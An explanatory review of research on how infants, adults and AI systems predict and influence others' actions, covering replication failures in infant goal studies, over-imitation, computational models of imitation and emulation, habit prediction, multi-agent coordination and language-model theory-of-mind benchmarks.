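An infant might be surprised by what a hand does without having predicted anything in particular, so a stricter test of prediction is where infants look before the hand arrives. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward showed 11-month-olds a hand that always grasped the same one of two toys. They then swapped the toys' positions and stopped the hand before it had clearly turned towards either. The infants looked towards the new position of the toy the hand had grasped before.

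Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, could not reproduce this result. They ran five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months, using human and animated agents, then tested another 104 people, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. In all of the experiments, infants looked where the earlier path had led instead of anticipating the goal at its new location. One experiment repeated Cannon and Woodward's directly. Ganglmayer and colleagues also point out that Daum and colleagues had obtained different results in 2012, with an animated fish that swam behind a screen.

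*The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) also challenges Woodward's original result. It repeated one of her experiments on video with 30 nine-month-olds. The original design tested only the old toy on a new path and the new toy on the old path, while the repeat tested all four combinations of toy and position. How long infants looked depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy it grabbed.

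Sirois and colleagues also had seven teams analyze the recordings of the infants' pupils, which widen in response to events. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about the pattern. So conclusions about what infants expect can depend on how researchers process the data.

Even infants who look ahead to a goal may not represent it as a goal. Sirois and colleagues describe a computer model (Gumbsch et al., 2021) that learned which events tend to follow which. It began to look ahead to the goal although it had no built-in mechanism for anticipating goals. By nine months, an infant has seen people pick up thousands of objects and could have learned to look ahead in the same way.

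Some of the earlier evidence stands despite these failures. Sirois and colleagues list many variations that did reproduce Woodward's result, with hands that pointed, poked or lifted, and the barrier experiments used a different kind of display. But a single repeat with 248 participants, most of them infants, deserves a lot of weight because most studies in the field are small. The evidence that infants notice a change of goal is now mixed, and the evidence that they use goals to predict the next movement is weak.

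A related finding also failed to replicate in a large study. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that when infants saw one character help a climber up a hill and another get in the way, they preferred the helper. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat the experiment. Of the 567 infants in the analysis, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. The infants may still have understood what the climber was trying to do, because the experiment measured only which character they preferred.

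### Switching on a light with your forehead

Imitation can also show what infants notice. Gergely argues in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds infer the reasons for an action and use them to decide whether to copy it.

The best-known evidence builds on a study by Andrew Meltzoff in which a woman leaned forward and switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched her did the same. Gergely and his colleagues repeated the experiment, except that for some infants the woman pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. The table shows what the infants did a week later.

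| What the infant had seen | Infants who used their forehead |
|---|---|
| The woman's hands were free | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| The woman was holding the blanket | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Gergely's group explained the difference by the woman's reasons for using her head. If her hands were free, using her head must have had some advantage. If she was holding a blanket, she had no choice, and an infant with free hands could use them instead. On this account, infants judge the same movement differently depending on the alternatives, rather than simply recording it.

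A simpler explanation is that the blanket distracted the infants. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, Moritz Daum's group tested this by giving infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. About 70 per cent then copied the head touch even though the woman's hands were occupied. Daum concluded that rational thinking is not the reason infants copy selectively at this age.

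That claim is stronger than one experiment can support. But the argument for rational imitation depended on the difference between the two conditions, which disappeared once the infants were used to the blanket. The original difference also amounted to only a handful of children. And every infant in Gergely's experiment touched the box by hand at some point, so those who used their heads did so in addition to using their hands.

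### Copying steps that do nothing

People care about more than goals when they copy others. Children often copy steps that don't help achieve the goal, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, chimpanzees who could see how a box worked skipped the useless steps, while three- and four-year-old children copied them.

In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) had 94 children aged five to eight watch a woman do five tasks, such as getting a toy duck out of a box. Each task included one pointless action, such as tapping the lid twice. The objects were simple and familiar, so the children were unlikely to think the action was necessary. The experimenter then asked the child, for example, to get the duck out as quickly as possible.

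Sixty-two per cent of the children copied at least one pointless action. Those who had watched the woman in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five, compared with 1.2 for those who had watched her on video. Older children copied more than younger ones. Afterwards the children rated how sensible or silly each action was. They rated the pointless actions they had copied as slightly sillier than the ones they had left out, so they evidently knew that tapping the lid did nothing.

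Marsh and colleagues conclude that children of this age copy for social reasons, perhaps to be like the demonstrator or to follow what they take to be the rules. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, describe other evidence for the rule-following explanation. Children say they had to do it the way they were shown, and they protest when somebody else leaves out the useless step. After seeing an adult twist a pin that did nothing 16 times, one three-year-old twisted it 161 times.

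Froese and Leavens think we normally see directly what others are trying to do, so we overlook the physical details of their movements. When an action makes no sense to us, we notice those details and copy them. They think children copy more than adults because so much adult behaviour, such as customs and rituals, doesn't make sense to them yet. This theory doesn't easily explain why older children copied more than younger ones in Marsh and colleagues' study, though it could if the older children were also more alert to social conventions.

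Adults also respond to movements themselves. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* describes a well-replicated finding that people start an action faster while watching someone else do a similar action than a different one. Many researchers take this as evidence that people simulate and predict others' actions using the same processes they use to act. If they are right, some of this prediction happens at the level of movements, below both goals and scripts.

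So people learn and remember details that a goal leaves out. A child who has learned to tap the lid has something like a script, and could use it to predict that the next adult will tap the lid too. The children in these experiments were not asked to make such a prediction.

### Copying a choice or working out the reason for it

In most of these studies, the experimenter has to guess from behaviour which method a person is using. *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) describes a task designed so that the two methods lead to different choices. Two groups of 30 people did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers registered their methods and predictions before testing the second group, which served as a replication.

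Each of the three slot machines in the task gave out green, blue or red tokens in proportions that everyone could see. At any time, one of them was out of use. Only one colour was worth anything at a time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of another player. They knew that this player had been told the valuable colour and was choosing the best machine, but they never saw how much money the player won. On the remaining trials, participants chose for themselves.

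Suppose the machines pay out as follows.

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The player has picked B several times because blue was valuable. Now the player picks A when both A and B are available. A is better than B only for getting green tokens, so green must have become valuable. On the next trial A is unavailable, so the participant must choose between B and C. A participant who copies the player's most frequent recent choice will pick B, while one who has worked out that the player wants green will pick C, which gives green 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for B.

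Charpentier and colleagues compared several models of what participants were doing. One inferred the valuable token and chose accordingly, which they call *emulation*. Another copied past choices. Their main model combined the two:

P(choice) = ω × P(choice | inferring the goal) + (1 − ω) × P(choice | copying).

The weight ω changes from trial to trial, rising when goal inference becomes more reliable relative to copying and falling when it becomes less reliable. If ω is 0.6, and goal inference gives machine C a probability of 0.9 while copying gives it 0.3, the combined prediction for C is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

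The researchers fitted each model to 24 people and tested it on the other six, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. Random guessing would be right half the time because there were two machines. If the researchers had registered several versions of a model before the second study, the table gives the most accurate one. An unregistered version of the shifting model scored 76.5 and 76.2 per cent.

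| Model of the participant | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the valuable token | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copies past choices | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Learns from the colour of the token paid out | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| Shifts between inferring and copying | 76.5% | 74.9% |

These percentages come from the 2019 preprint. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), also concludes that people give more weight to whichever strategy is more reliable at the time.

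Copying did slightly better than goal inference by this measure, but goal inference did better on a second measure of fit, which accounts for the number of settings in each model. The table therefore does not show that people mostly copy. A model that shifts between copying and goal inference did best on both measures.

### What shifts the balance

The experimenters varied two things to find out what makes people change strategy. The valuable colour changed once in steady blocks of 30 trials and five times in unsteady ones. Frequent changes make the player's choices less consistent and so harder to copy. The experimenters also made the machines' proportions either clear (75, 20 and 5 per cent, as in the example) or murky (50, 30 and 20 per cent). Murky proportions make it harder to work out which machine is best for a given colour, but they don't make the player less consistent.

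Participants relied most on goal inference when the valuable colour changed often and the proportions were clear, with an average weight ω of 0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The weight fell to 0.47 and 0.43 when the colour was steady and the proportions were unclear. The shifts were consistent but modest, so people were mixing the two strategies in every condition.

The brain scans partly support this account. In both groups, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the left temporoparietal junction tracked how reliable goal inference was. Signals for the reliability of copying appeared only in the first group.

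The results fit the case for inferring goals in one respect, since people relied more on inferring what the player wanted when circumstances kept changing, which was also when doing so was most useful. But the task measured how people learn from others, and nobody asked participants to predict which machine the player would choose next. Goal inference also depended on the assumption that the player was well informed and choosing optimally. Participants knew this was true, but someone watching a stranger at a real slot machine couldn't be sure of it.

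### Copying without asking why

People may not infer goals at all if they have an easier way to learn. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, gave participants pairs of symbols. Each choice won or lost a point, and one symbol in each pair won more often. Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol a demonstrator had picked, but not whether it had won a point. They thought the demonstrator was another participant, but it was a computer. A "skilled" demonstrator picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time and an "unskilled" one 20 per cent.

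One model assumed that participants used inverse reinforcement learning to infer which symbol the other person preferred, and leaned towards it. Another assumed that seeing someone pick a symbol simply made participants value it more, as if it had paid off. If Q is how much a participant values a symbol, the second model changes it to

Q + α(1 − Q)

every time the demonstrator picks it, where α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.2, a symbol valued at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one demonstration and 0.68 after two. The participant needs no idea of what the other person wants.

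The simpler model fitted the data better in both of the researchers' experiments, with 24 and 44 people, when the demonstrator was skilled. It also gave a better fit to data from an earlier experiment with 302 people. When the demonstrator was unskilled, participants mostly ignored the demonstrations. They seem to have recognised poor choices by comparing them with their own opinions, since the fit improved further when the model assumed that people copy more from demonstrators who agree with them.

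The task may have encouraged copying, because participants had to select the demonstrator's symbol themselves before they could go on. They also had their own wins and losses to learn from, unlike the people in Charpentier and colleagues' study.

Najar and colleagues suggest that people might model another person only when they need to or when an experimenter asks them to predict what that person will do. If so, studies that ask for predictions or judgements about goals, including Baker's, may overestimate how often people think about others' goals without being asked.

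### Shortcuts and door knobs

A commuter who has taken the same road home for months may drive straight past a new shortcut. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether observers take such habits into account.

In one study, 264 people looked at a simple map and predicted an agent's route between work and home. After each prediction, they saw the agent take the shorter of two routes. One group saw this twice and another saw it eight times. When a new shortcut opened, 94 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second expected the agent to use it.

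So repetition made only a small difference. Gershman and colleagues compare this with a study of people navigating a virtual maze. After repeating a route nine times, most participants missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is loose because the participants, unlike the observers, didn't see the maze from above with the shortcut marked. Still, it suggests that observers expected the agent to be more rational than real people are.

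Observers know about habits. When the researchers revealed that the agent had stuck to its old route, which participants hadn't predicted, 43 per cent of those who had seen two repetitions and 57 per cent of those who had seen eight explained it with words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot".

In two further experiments, people estimated how likely a man called Bob was to miss the shortcut after between 5 and 100 days of commuting. The 51 people who were told that Bob might have formed a habit put the chance at about 30 per cent after five days, rising to about 50 per cent after many more. The 33 people whose instructions didn't mention habits gave much the same answer however long Bob had been commuting, so people seemed to need a reminder to use what they knew about habits.

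People needed less prompting when the action was short and routine. In another experiment, a man starting a new job is told that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The table gives the average answers, including those from a later experiment that varied how quickly he acted.

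| How he acts | His knobs at home turn clockwise | His knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 83 | 41 |
| He is late and turns the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| He has plenty of time and hesitates first | 84 | 64 |

When habit and goal conflicted, participants tended to predict that the man would follow his habit, even though he knew the door would jam. Their predictions shifted further towards habit if he was rushing, and back towards the goal if he paused. This matches research on real habits, which finds that people who respond quickly tend to act more on habit. Gershman and colleagues aren't sure why the door knob story made participants think of habits and the commute story didn't. People may think of navigation as something one plans, or the door knob story may have drawn attention to the man's habits by describing his knobs at home.

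The door-knob answers come from a story, so nobody can say whether 41 was too high or too low. But the shortcut study is the clearest reason not to assume that the methods people use are the best ones. Participants assumed that the agent would plan sensibly, which is easy to do and needs little data. An observer who predicted "the same as last time" would have been right about the agent in that study, because the researchers had fixed its route in advance, and might well have done better with real navigators after enough repetitions.

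### Opponents who adapt

In a competitive game, an opponent may change strategy because of what you do. In 2008 Alan Hampton, Peter Bossaerts and John O'Doherty scanned people's brains while they played a simple two-player strategy game. The researchers compared three accounts of how the players learned. In the first, players repeat moves that have been rewarded. In the second, they predict the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before, as in fictitious play. In the third, they also allow for how their own moves influence the opponent. The third account fitted people's choices best.

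This kind of player goes one step beyond counting moves but doesn't work out the opponent's whole chain of reasoning. The results were similar in Zhu and colleagues' games, where models in which players think only one or two steps ahead captured most of what the researchers' neural network could predict.

Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau asked in 2014 whether thinking about an opponent's mind helps. Their participants played repeated games against computer programs, some of which modelled the participant's beliefs. The researchers told some participants that they were playing against another person and others that they were gambling, as in a casino, but both groups faced the same programs. People who thought they had a human opponent beat the programs that modelled their beliefs, while those who thought they were gambling lost to them. Models of reasoning about another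 mind also explained participants' choices best only when participants believed they were facing a person.

This is some of the best evidence that treating an opponent as a thinking agent improves prediction, because participants' scores depended on their predictions and only the description of the task changed. But the programs did reason about the participant, so people who assumed they faced a mind were roughly right. The same assumption might have led them to look for cunning that wasn't there if the opponent had followed a fixed pattern.

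### Predicting a robot

People also increasingly have to predict what machines will do, such as whether a self-driving car is about to change lanes. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* that people first recognise a broad pattern, such as "merging", and then make a rough prediction that fits it. They support this by citing a 2014 article on pattern processing in the human brain, so most of the evidence has to come from their own experiment.

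They trained two neural networks to predict a robot's movements. Both summarise what the robot has just done in a short code, like the latent strategies in LILI. One network can use any values in its code, while the other is limited to a small fixed set. A code with three entries, each either −1 or 1, allows only 2³ = 8 patterns. The researchers expected the predictions of the network with the limited code to be closer to people's predictions.

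Twenty-two people then made predictions in two simulated settings. In one, two cars drove side by side on a highway, and in the other, a robot and a person each moved towards a goal among obstacles. In every trial, participants watched four complete interactions and the beginning of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three moves from five different starting positions. In both settings, the coarser network predicted directions closer to those the participants predicted.

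The patterns that best matched people's predictions were merging left or right on the highway and moving towards particular goals among the obstacles. A "high-level pattern" can therefore be a manoeuvre or a destination, and the experiment doesn't show which one people had in mind. Neither network used a planner to infer goals, so the study compares two ways of summarising behaviour rather than goal prediction with action prediction.

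Parekh and colleagues also tested the networks on recordings of real traffic at roundabouts and junctions, and the coarser network again did better. They present this as evidence about how drivers predict one another. But the test compared the networks' predictions with what the cars did next, and nobody asked the drivers what they expected, so the result shows only that the coarser network predicted the cars better.

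### What usually comes next

People can also predict an action from the one before it, without thinking of a goal. Someone who is cooking will probably eat soon, and someone who is running may well shower afterwards. In 2021, Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir tested how much people know about such sequences. They asked participants to rate how likely one action was to follow another, then compared the ratings with how often the actions followed each other in four large datasets on everyday behaviour.

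In five preregistered studies by Thornton and Tamir, people's ratings of how likely one action was to follow another tracked how often it actually did. These studies compared people's judgements with real behaviour, whereas most experiments on goals compare them with a model or with an agent the experimenter invented. People did well using only the current action.

Thornton and Tamir found that people seemed to predict actions using what they knew about the actions themselves, as well as their memory of sequences. The researchers describe actions along six dimensions, such as how abstract an action is and whether it involves food. People expected actions that were similar on these dimensions to follow one another.

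The finding supports action-level prediction, but not conclusively, because participants could have reached the same ratings by reasoning about goals. A participant asked what follows cooking can recall seeing many people cook and then eat, or can reason that people cook because they want to eat. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases where the usual sequence and the goal suggest different actions. For example, a restaurant cook will probably make another meal instead of eating the first.

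## Whether knowing intentions helps a machine act well around others

People also use what they know about each other to change what happens next, as when they cheer up a friend or warn a driver. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They compare this neglect to treating a theory of cooking as a way of guessing what will come out of the kitchen. In their view, a statistical model of past behaviour is often good enough to predict familiar events, but changing what a person does requires a model of the beliefs and desires that cause it.

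### Getting Harold to the food truck

In their example, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning he saw it in the north car park, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north, because he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is still there. If she has watched him for long enough, she could also predict this without thinking about his mind, by using the rule that Harold goes wherever he last saw the truck.

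The rule is less helpful in strange situations. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty car park, but not how he would react to finding someone or something unexpected there.

Now suppose that Grace wants Harold to find his lunch. She has noticed that he leaves by the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so in her experience the door he uses predicts where he is going. But if she persuades him to use the south door today, he will walk out and turn north. Her experience gives her

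P(Harold goes south | he chooses the south door),

which is close to 100 per cent. She needs

P(Harold goes south | she gets him to use the south door),

which is close to zero. Harold's belief about the truck causes both his choice of door and his destination, so changing the door doesn't change the destination. Grace has to change the belief. She could tell him to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck.

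In a harder version, Grace doesn't want their colleague Luke to find out where the truck is. She tells Harold, in front of Luke, that there are free t-shirts in the south car park. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only Harold goes. People don't normally find a food truck by hearing about t-shirts, so a record of past behaviour would be unlikely to suggest this plan.

Ho and colleagues accept that such planning is demanding. Grace has to search through many possible actions and compare the candidates to find one that leads to something unlikely, whereas prediction only requires her to work out what will probably happen. They think statistical prediction and habit are enough for many everyday problems. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it out of habit.

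### Could a record of actions do the same?

Grace's records mislead her because they cover only what Harold did when left alone. She could instead record what he does after each thing she says. If she tries each remark on randomly chosen days, she will learn that suggesting the south door doesn't work and that mentioning the south window does. This record describes the effects of her own actions, so she can use it to choose what to say, but it doesn't include Harold's beliefs or desires.

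A machine does not always need a model of others' beliefs and desires to influence their behaviour. Swamy and colleagues' action-level learner predicted how a driver would respond to each plan the robot car might follow, and it matched the goal-based learner when given enough suitable data. The LILI robot learned to influence where its air-hockey opponent aimed without any label for what the opponent wanted.

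A model of what people want and expect helps predict how they will respond to actions nobody has tried. Suppose Grace could make any of ten announcements, each about a different free item, to any of ten colleagues, each of whom wants just one of the items. A table of their responses would need 100 entries, but Grace could predict all 100 from 20 facts: which item each announcement makes people expect, and which item each colleague wants. A neural network might also guess some untried combinations by treating similar colleagues alike, but it would have to learn the pattern from data. Collecting that data could do harm, since colleagues might stop trusting Grace if she tested them with false announcements.

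### Changing what a simulated walker believes

If a machine stores beliefs and desires separately, its user should be able to change one and see how the prediction changes. Doering, Malladi and colleagues built a neural network for this purpose and tested it on simulated pedestrians (*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, 2026).

The pedestrians walk around a map with 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe some places are closed. On every trip, a pedestrian picks a category, chooses a place in it that it believes is open, and takes a nearly direct route. The network takes as input ten of the pedestrian's other trips, five recent trips, and the current path so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path alone. In training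 it received the true preferences and beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

The table shows how often each method's top guess was right for unfamiliar pedestrians with unfamiliar combinations of beliefs.

| Method | Half the path seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|
| Place the pedestrian visited most | 14% | 14% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 28% | 44% |
| Network that also sees other trips | 28% | 42% |
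| Same, but also trained to estimate beliefs and preferences | 29% | 45% |
| Network that predicts through its estimates of beliefs and preferences | 38% | 56% |
| Inverse planning | 40% | 94% |

Two of the networks learned to estimate beliefs and preferences from the same data, and the one that had to base its predictions on those estimates did better. This is evidence that inferring mental states first can help, at least when the behaviour comes from beliefs and desires of the assumed kind. The inverse planner also had the advantage of a built-in model of how pedestrians choose routes. Once the whole path is visible, the destination is where it ends, but the networks average over all the points on the path and often fail to identify the destination.

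Doering and colleagues then replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a liking for another category, which raised the predicted probability of going to that category by about 14 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on how they built the replacement. Changing the estimated beliefs had much less effect. Marking a pedestrian's true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because these pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed.

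They also gave the simulated pedestrian the same new belief or preference and checked where it went. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's destination in 9 to 22 per cent of cases after a change of preference, and in 6 to 9 per cent after a change of belief. Choosing one of the 24 places at random would match about 4 per cent of the time.

So the network is worst at predicting the effect of a new belief, which is what Grace needs. It has a separate set of numbers for beliefs but seems to have learned to rely on them very little. A version with no belief estimates predicted destinations about as accurately. In the main experiments, no pedestrian believed that more than five places were closed, so the network had few examples of false beliefs making a difference.

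### Adapting to an unfamiliar cook

A machine may also have to adapt to a partner it can't change. In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the dish. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used this game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* to test whether inferring a partner's intentions helps an agent work with a partner it has never met.

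The usual approach is to train one agent with many partners, but it often settles on a single way of playing that works reasonably well with most of them. Ni and colleagues' system, TBS, trains several specialists and chooses between them during the game. It starts with ten pairs of simulated cooks, trained with different random rewards so that they develop different habits. It then measures how similar two pairs A and B are by swapping their members:

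s(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)),

where J is the average score of the two cooks in brackets. If each original pair scores 200, and the mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7. TBS groups similar pairs together and trains one specialist to work with each group.

To choose a specialist, TBS predicts which of 44 labelled actions the partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion from the pile. A general network learned to make these predictions from all the groups, and each group also has its own network that learned from that group alone. At every step, TBS finds the group network whose predictions so far have been closest to the general network's and uses that group's specialist.

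Ni and colleagues tested TBS with ten new simulated partners in seven kitchens. TBS did at least as well as the single generalist in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. On average, it also beat two other ways of selecting an agent during the game, and it did far better than picking an agent at random. Its average scaled reward stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 whether it used two groups or five. In the hardest kitchen, both TBS and the generalist improved as the number of training agents rose from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more.

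These results are good evidence that adapting to a partner works better than treating all partners alike. They are weaker evidence that this holds for human partners, because all the partners were programs and the new ones had the same kind of training as the old ones.

### When the partner is a copy

Many teams of AI agents consist of copies of one language model, which makes prediction harder because the copies tend to reason alike. Suppose two copies must take different balls, and each expects the other to take the red one. Both choose blue and collide. If each then expects the other to try blue again, both choose red and collide again.

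In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with two agents that had to take eight targets within ten steps. The agents chose at the same time and could not communicate. In competitive tasks, an agent could take a target only if the other chose a different one. In cooperative tasks, both had to choose the same target. Mixed tasks contained both kinds.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the competitive task. If both agents use the same probabilities to choose among K targets, their chance of choosing different ones is at most 1 − 1/K. Their chance of taking all eight in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most

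7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27 per cent.

They have six spare steps, but every collision uses one up.

In Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, each agent plans from the scene and its public role, Leader or Follower, without predicting the other agent. It works out whether each target needs one agent or both, plans how to divide the whole job, and does the part that belongs to its role. For example, the Leader might start at the top of the list and the Follower halfway down. The agents are copies that reason alike, so they usually arrive at the same division. The table shows how often each method took all eight targets in time.

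| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction of the other agent | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other agent's next choice | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Infer its intention as well | 69% | 72% | 35% |
| Test hypotheses about its strategy | 66% | 62% | 47% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

In the competitive tasks, the plain predictor correctly predicted the other agent's next choice 34 per cent of the time at the first step and 31 per cent afterwards, when it could see what the other agent had done so far. The method that inferred intentions was right about 30 per cent of the time in both cases. In the cooperative tasks, the plain predictor was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but agents performed better without predicting anything.

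Prediction still raised success in the competitive tasks from 41 to 73 per cent. The agents only had to choose differently, and even a wrong prediction can lead them to do that. Similarly, wrong predictions sometimes led Swamy and colleagues' robot car to a good plan.

Predicting everyone also became harder as groups grew. In another game, agents took what they wanted from a shared resource that collapsed if they took too much. With 100 agents, the hypothesis-testing method named an average of 92 of the 99 others in each prediction. It lost 48 per cent of its decisions because its answers were too long or the program could not read them. The plain predictor named 26 others but still lost 37 per cent. The intention-inferring method lost 7 per cent because it considered only six others.

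Even an accurate prediction can do harm in this game, because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first. With five agents, the resource lasted for an average of 32 per cent of the game under plain prediction and 85 per cent under Theory of Scene.

Yuan and colleagues' results are mostly evidence against having an agent predict copies of itself. The plain predictor's average success over the three kinds of task rose from 71 to 84 per cent when the second agent used a different, capable language model, but was 66 per cent when the second model was weaker. Prediction also helped in Overcooked, where it raised output by 41 per cent over agents that made no predictions. Theory of Scene raised output by 67 per cent, and a predictor that also received Theory of Scene's instructions for reading the scene raised it by 66 per cent.

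Theory of Scene depends on the agents having different roles. When both agents had the same description and chose without randomness, it succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of competitive tasks. Agents with different roles could coordinate because each role came with expected behaviour, as the roles of cashier and judge do in Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's account.

### Inferring a mental state without using it

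A language model can also correctly infer what someone knows and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary knows about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

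| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

The models almost always correctly identified that the person didn't know, but often predicted behaviour as if the person did. Asking a model to think step by step helped only sometimes. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because the snake was dangerous, although the neighbour couldn't have known about it.

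Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on reasonableness, compared with only 77 and 39 per cent with step-by-step thinking. The reminder added no facts about the story, which is direct evidence that stating a mental state first can make an action easier to predict. However, the stories favour this result because in every one the person's behaviour depends on what they don't know.

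GPT-5 was the newest model in the test, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so these scores probably don't describe today's best models. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes a "knowing-doing gap" between predicting what others will do and acting on the prediction.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call these two abilities *literal* and *functional* theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured how well a player adapted by its average loss compared with perfect play,

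(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is what the best reply would have earned in round t, and rₜ is what the player earned. Someone who chooses at random loses 1 point a round by this measure. The last column shows how much each player would have lost by always playing the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had used its predictions |
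|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller 32B version) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted most of its partner's moves but played only slightly better than chance. A later model, Llama 3 70B, still lost 0.24 points a round when the researchers told it the partner's actual next move. The DeepSeek model played very well but predicted badly. It was also unreliable against partners that used tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, it predicted 89 per cent of such a partner's moves but lost 4.8 points a round, while the table-based learner lost 0.25.

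The table-based learner did not represent goals or beliefs. It predicted by counting which moves had followed which, and learned separately which replies worked well. Riemer and colleagues point out that learners with and without an explicit model of the other agent can in principle express the same behaviour. They may still need different amounts of experience to learn it, and a partner that never changes its move is about the easiest to learn.

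### Which level should a machine represent?

TBS gives some evidence on whether a machine needs to represent intentions or can use actions instead. Ni and colleagues replaced its 44 intentions with 11 or 6 broader ones, and then with the game's six basic actions. All four versions performed about equally well. Intentions did slightly better than basic actions, and longer lists of intentions did slightly better than shorter ones, probably because a short list can make two different strategies look the same.

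The small difference is to be expected, since the intentions TBS predicts are close to actions. The researchers labelled each moment with whatever the partner next picked up, put down or delivered. TBS also uses its predictions only to choose among a few specialists, and many kinds of prediction may be precise enough for that.

A higher level could help Doering and colleagues' network more, because the network had to predict a destination many steps away. Its predictions got much worse without its estimates of preferences but barely changed without its estimates of beliefs. A designer can run the same kind of test by removing each part of the model and seeing whether the machine acts worse. LILI does something similar automatically, because nothing in its training favors keeping details of an opponent that don't affect the robot.

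### When should it switch?

Some partners need closer modelling than others, and some change strategy during a game. TBS did best when it reconsidered its choice of specialist at every step, and worse the longer it kept each one. It also generally did better when it based the choice on more of the partner's past behaviour. Most of that advantage probably came from partners whose strategy didn't change. If a partner switched strategy halfway through, old observations would make TBS slower to adapt.

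In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should first decide whether to model another mind, and how deeply. When people cooperate, they can often rely on shared norms and think very little about each other's beliefs. In competition, deeper reasoning helps them avoid being tricked, but too much of it during cooperation can lead an agent to suspect harm where none is intended.

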